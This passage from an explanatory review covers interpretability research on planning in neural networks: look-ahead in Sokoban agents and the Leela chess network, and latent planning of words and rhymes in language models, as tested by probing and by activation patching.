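To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They tried to redirect the agent with the same kind of edit that Nanda and colleagues used in Othello-GPT, adding the probe's vector for a label to the numbers for a square. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent to walk in one set of 200 puzzles and paths for pushing a box in another. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

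| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe's vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe's vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits also worked fairly often, though their success varied widely between sets of vectors. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the network enough that it avoids the short route. But the probe's vectors worked much more often, and in the published examples the decoded plan also switched to the long route. The researchers had marked only the start of that route, so the network had apparently computed the rest, which is better evidence of planning than the change in behaviour alone.

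Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same kind of network on harder, standard puzzles. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then edited the network to change what each of several probes predicted and counted how often the agent's actions changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best of the alternatives |
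|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last column counts a case as a success if at least one of the alternatives worked. Taufeeque and colleagues added it because the agent often resisted edits that would have pushed a box into a place where it would get stuck.

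The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's steps, but editing the signals that either probe found had little effect. From decoding alone, the researchers might have concluded that all of these signals were parts of the plan. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes, and the agent's steps may largely follow from where the boxes need to go.

The 7.1% for the agent's steps is far below Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%, but Bush and colleagues edited whole stretches of a route, in puzzles where the alternative also led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, so the other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent therefore keeps revising its plan as it goes, rather than carrying out a fixed list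 of moves.

The agent also seems to take time to plan. It sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they gave it a small bonus for standing still, it stood still more and circled less, but the total time it spent on the two stayed the same.

The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best. They found no sign that the network holds competing plans at the same time or compares their values, and conclude with low confidence that it doesn't. It may instead keep repairing a single plan until that plan works. That would still be planning in the sense used here, as long as the repairs depend on where each push would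 lead.

### Looking ahead in chess

Learned look-ahead appears in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, as well as in Sokoban networks built for research. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes one position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for each legal move.

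"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that doesn't look ahead would be unlikely to give up the knight.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added, and copied one square's activations into the run on the original position. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid simple features that both networks use.

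Patching the square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect on the first move. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the key moves or the alteration reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while blocking all 4,095 other connections in the same component usually did less. A probe could identify the player's move after next with 92% accuracy.

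The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose an earlier one, which controller A never does. The experiment tested only puzzles that Leela had solved and that had a single best line. It shows that the network can look ahead along that line, but not how often it does so in ordinary games or whether it compares several lines.

### A solution the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the same chess network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. They used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the final stage that picks a move. This shows which move the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

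In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer ranked the correct move first but the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They kept only puzzles where the network could play the rest of the winning line after being given the correct first move, meaning that it gave each of its own later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

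Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests to check whether look-ahead had failed, and found that it hadn't. The square of the later move still had an outsized effect, and blocking the same connection still lowered the probability of the correct move. A probe identified the later move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones, though probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

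The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. But the researchers had to run the network on both resulting positions to get these estimates. When the network chooses a move, its input is only the position before the move, so the 97.0% doesn't mean that it had both estimates and failed to use them.

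A small calculation shows how a plan can be active but lose. Suppose the network is choosing between a sacrifice and a retreat. Its look-ahead adds 2 to the score of the sacrifice, and a learned preference for safe play adds 3 to the score of the retreat. The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials:

P(sacrifice) = e² / (e² + e³) = 27%

The network retreats. If researchers block the look-ahead, the probability of the sacrifice falls to 1 / (1 + e³), or 5%, so they can tell that the look-ahead made the sacrifice more likely even though it didn't determine the move. If they halve the preference for safety instead, the probability rises to 62%, and the network makes the sacrifice.

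Sandmann and colleagues did something similar to the last step. They first used another chess program's formulas for properties such as king safety to measure what each layer favours. Later layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack. They then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's moves. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

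This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that the edit only recovered solutions the network had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Bold moves are often right in puzzles, so making the network favor them would help even where it had not found a solution. The edit also caused 519 new successes and 129 new failures in that set.

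The network is trained to predict how the search program divides its search among the possible moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the correct move, so the preference doesn't come from the training target. They suggest that the network learned to play safely because this usually works, and that it also does so in rare positions where safe play fails.

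Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats behaved similarly, since their habit of turning overrode their knowledge of where the food was. A researcher may therefore decode a plan correctly, and even show that it affects the odds of an action, but still predict the wrong action.

### Planning to say "accountant"

Language models choose words rather than moves, but they sometimes have to choose one word to fit another that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this to define latent planning, meaning planning that a model doesn't write out. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

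- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
- *Backward planning*: it also causes the model to choose earlier words that make the later one fit.

This is stricter than requiring that an observer can decode the future word. Relying on decoding alone would be like counting controller A's fixed route as a plan. The second condition also excludes cases where the model represents a word early without that affecting the words before it. For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

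Hanna and Ameisen's main example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" rather than "a", the model has to take the next noun into account. They tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All of them usually got the more common article, "a", right. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14-billion model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

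The researchers then split the models' activations into features and found some that represent "accountant" before the model writes the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases where the model had been right. Making them five times stronger made "an" more likely in cases where the model had been wrong, including in the two mid-sized models. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which a model can produce without planning.

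The "accountant" features favour "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote the right article. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the "accountant" features but held the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. A model could still treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. That is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

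The evidence for planning over longer stretches is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and changed the features for its rhyme. For perfect rhymes, the two largest models ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This meets the first condition. But the words leading up to the rhyme fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the experiment gives little support for the second condition.

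Lindsey and colleagues had found more evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After a line ending in "grab it", the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the planned word, the words before it changed too. Hanna and Ameisen saw some signs of this in ordinary prose, where strengthening a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". Such cases were more common in larger models but still rare.

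### Where a model keeps its rhyme

If a model plans the second line before it starts writing it, it might store information about the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this information in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme much better than a probe at the next word.

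Ma and Rui then patched the models. Given a first line ending in "fright", a model might end the next line with "night". They replaced the model's activations at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear" instead. They used five pairs of words.

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
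|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the information at the line break. The other models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they needed it, much as a language-model agent can reread a map in its prompt. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

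Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Patching only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of words, but patching random heads had no effect.

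Even in this model, the stored information may be only the sound that the line has to end with. Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, not whether the model chose the earlier words to lead up to it. Their result therefore supports forward planning, but they didn't test for backward planning.

### A planned word and a planned outcome

A language model that plans to write "accountant" needs information about which article goes with that word. It doesn't need to predict how its actions affect anything outside the text, because a word it chooses always appears on the page. In a maze, by contrast, walls can block an agent's moves, and in Sokoban, one push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Evidence that a language model plans words is therefore weak evidence that the same model, acting as an agent, predicts the results of its moves.

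How a model is trained may also affect whether it plans. During ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" before it predicts the noun, so it never has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. The Sokoban network learned this way, and many current language-model agents have had some reinforcement learning.

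None of these experiments changed the value of the outcome. The Sokoban agent plans how to get boxes onto targets, but nobody tested whether it would stop if filling a target became worthless. This would be hard to test with the methods used on rats, because the agent never observes its reward. The experiments on it are good evidence that it plans, but they don't show whether the outcome's current value guides its plans.

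For the language-model agent that Arghal and colleagues studied, the closest test would use a grid with a short route and a long one. Researchers would edit the activations so that the decoded route no longer crossed a square several moves ahead on the short route, then see whether the agent set off along the long one. They would also have to check whether the edit changed the reasoning that the model writes before each move. If it did, the agent might be planning in that text, and changing a step in the text would be a more direct test.
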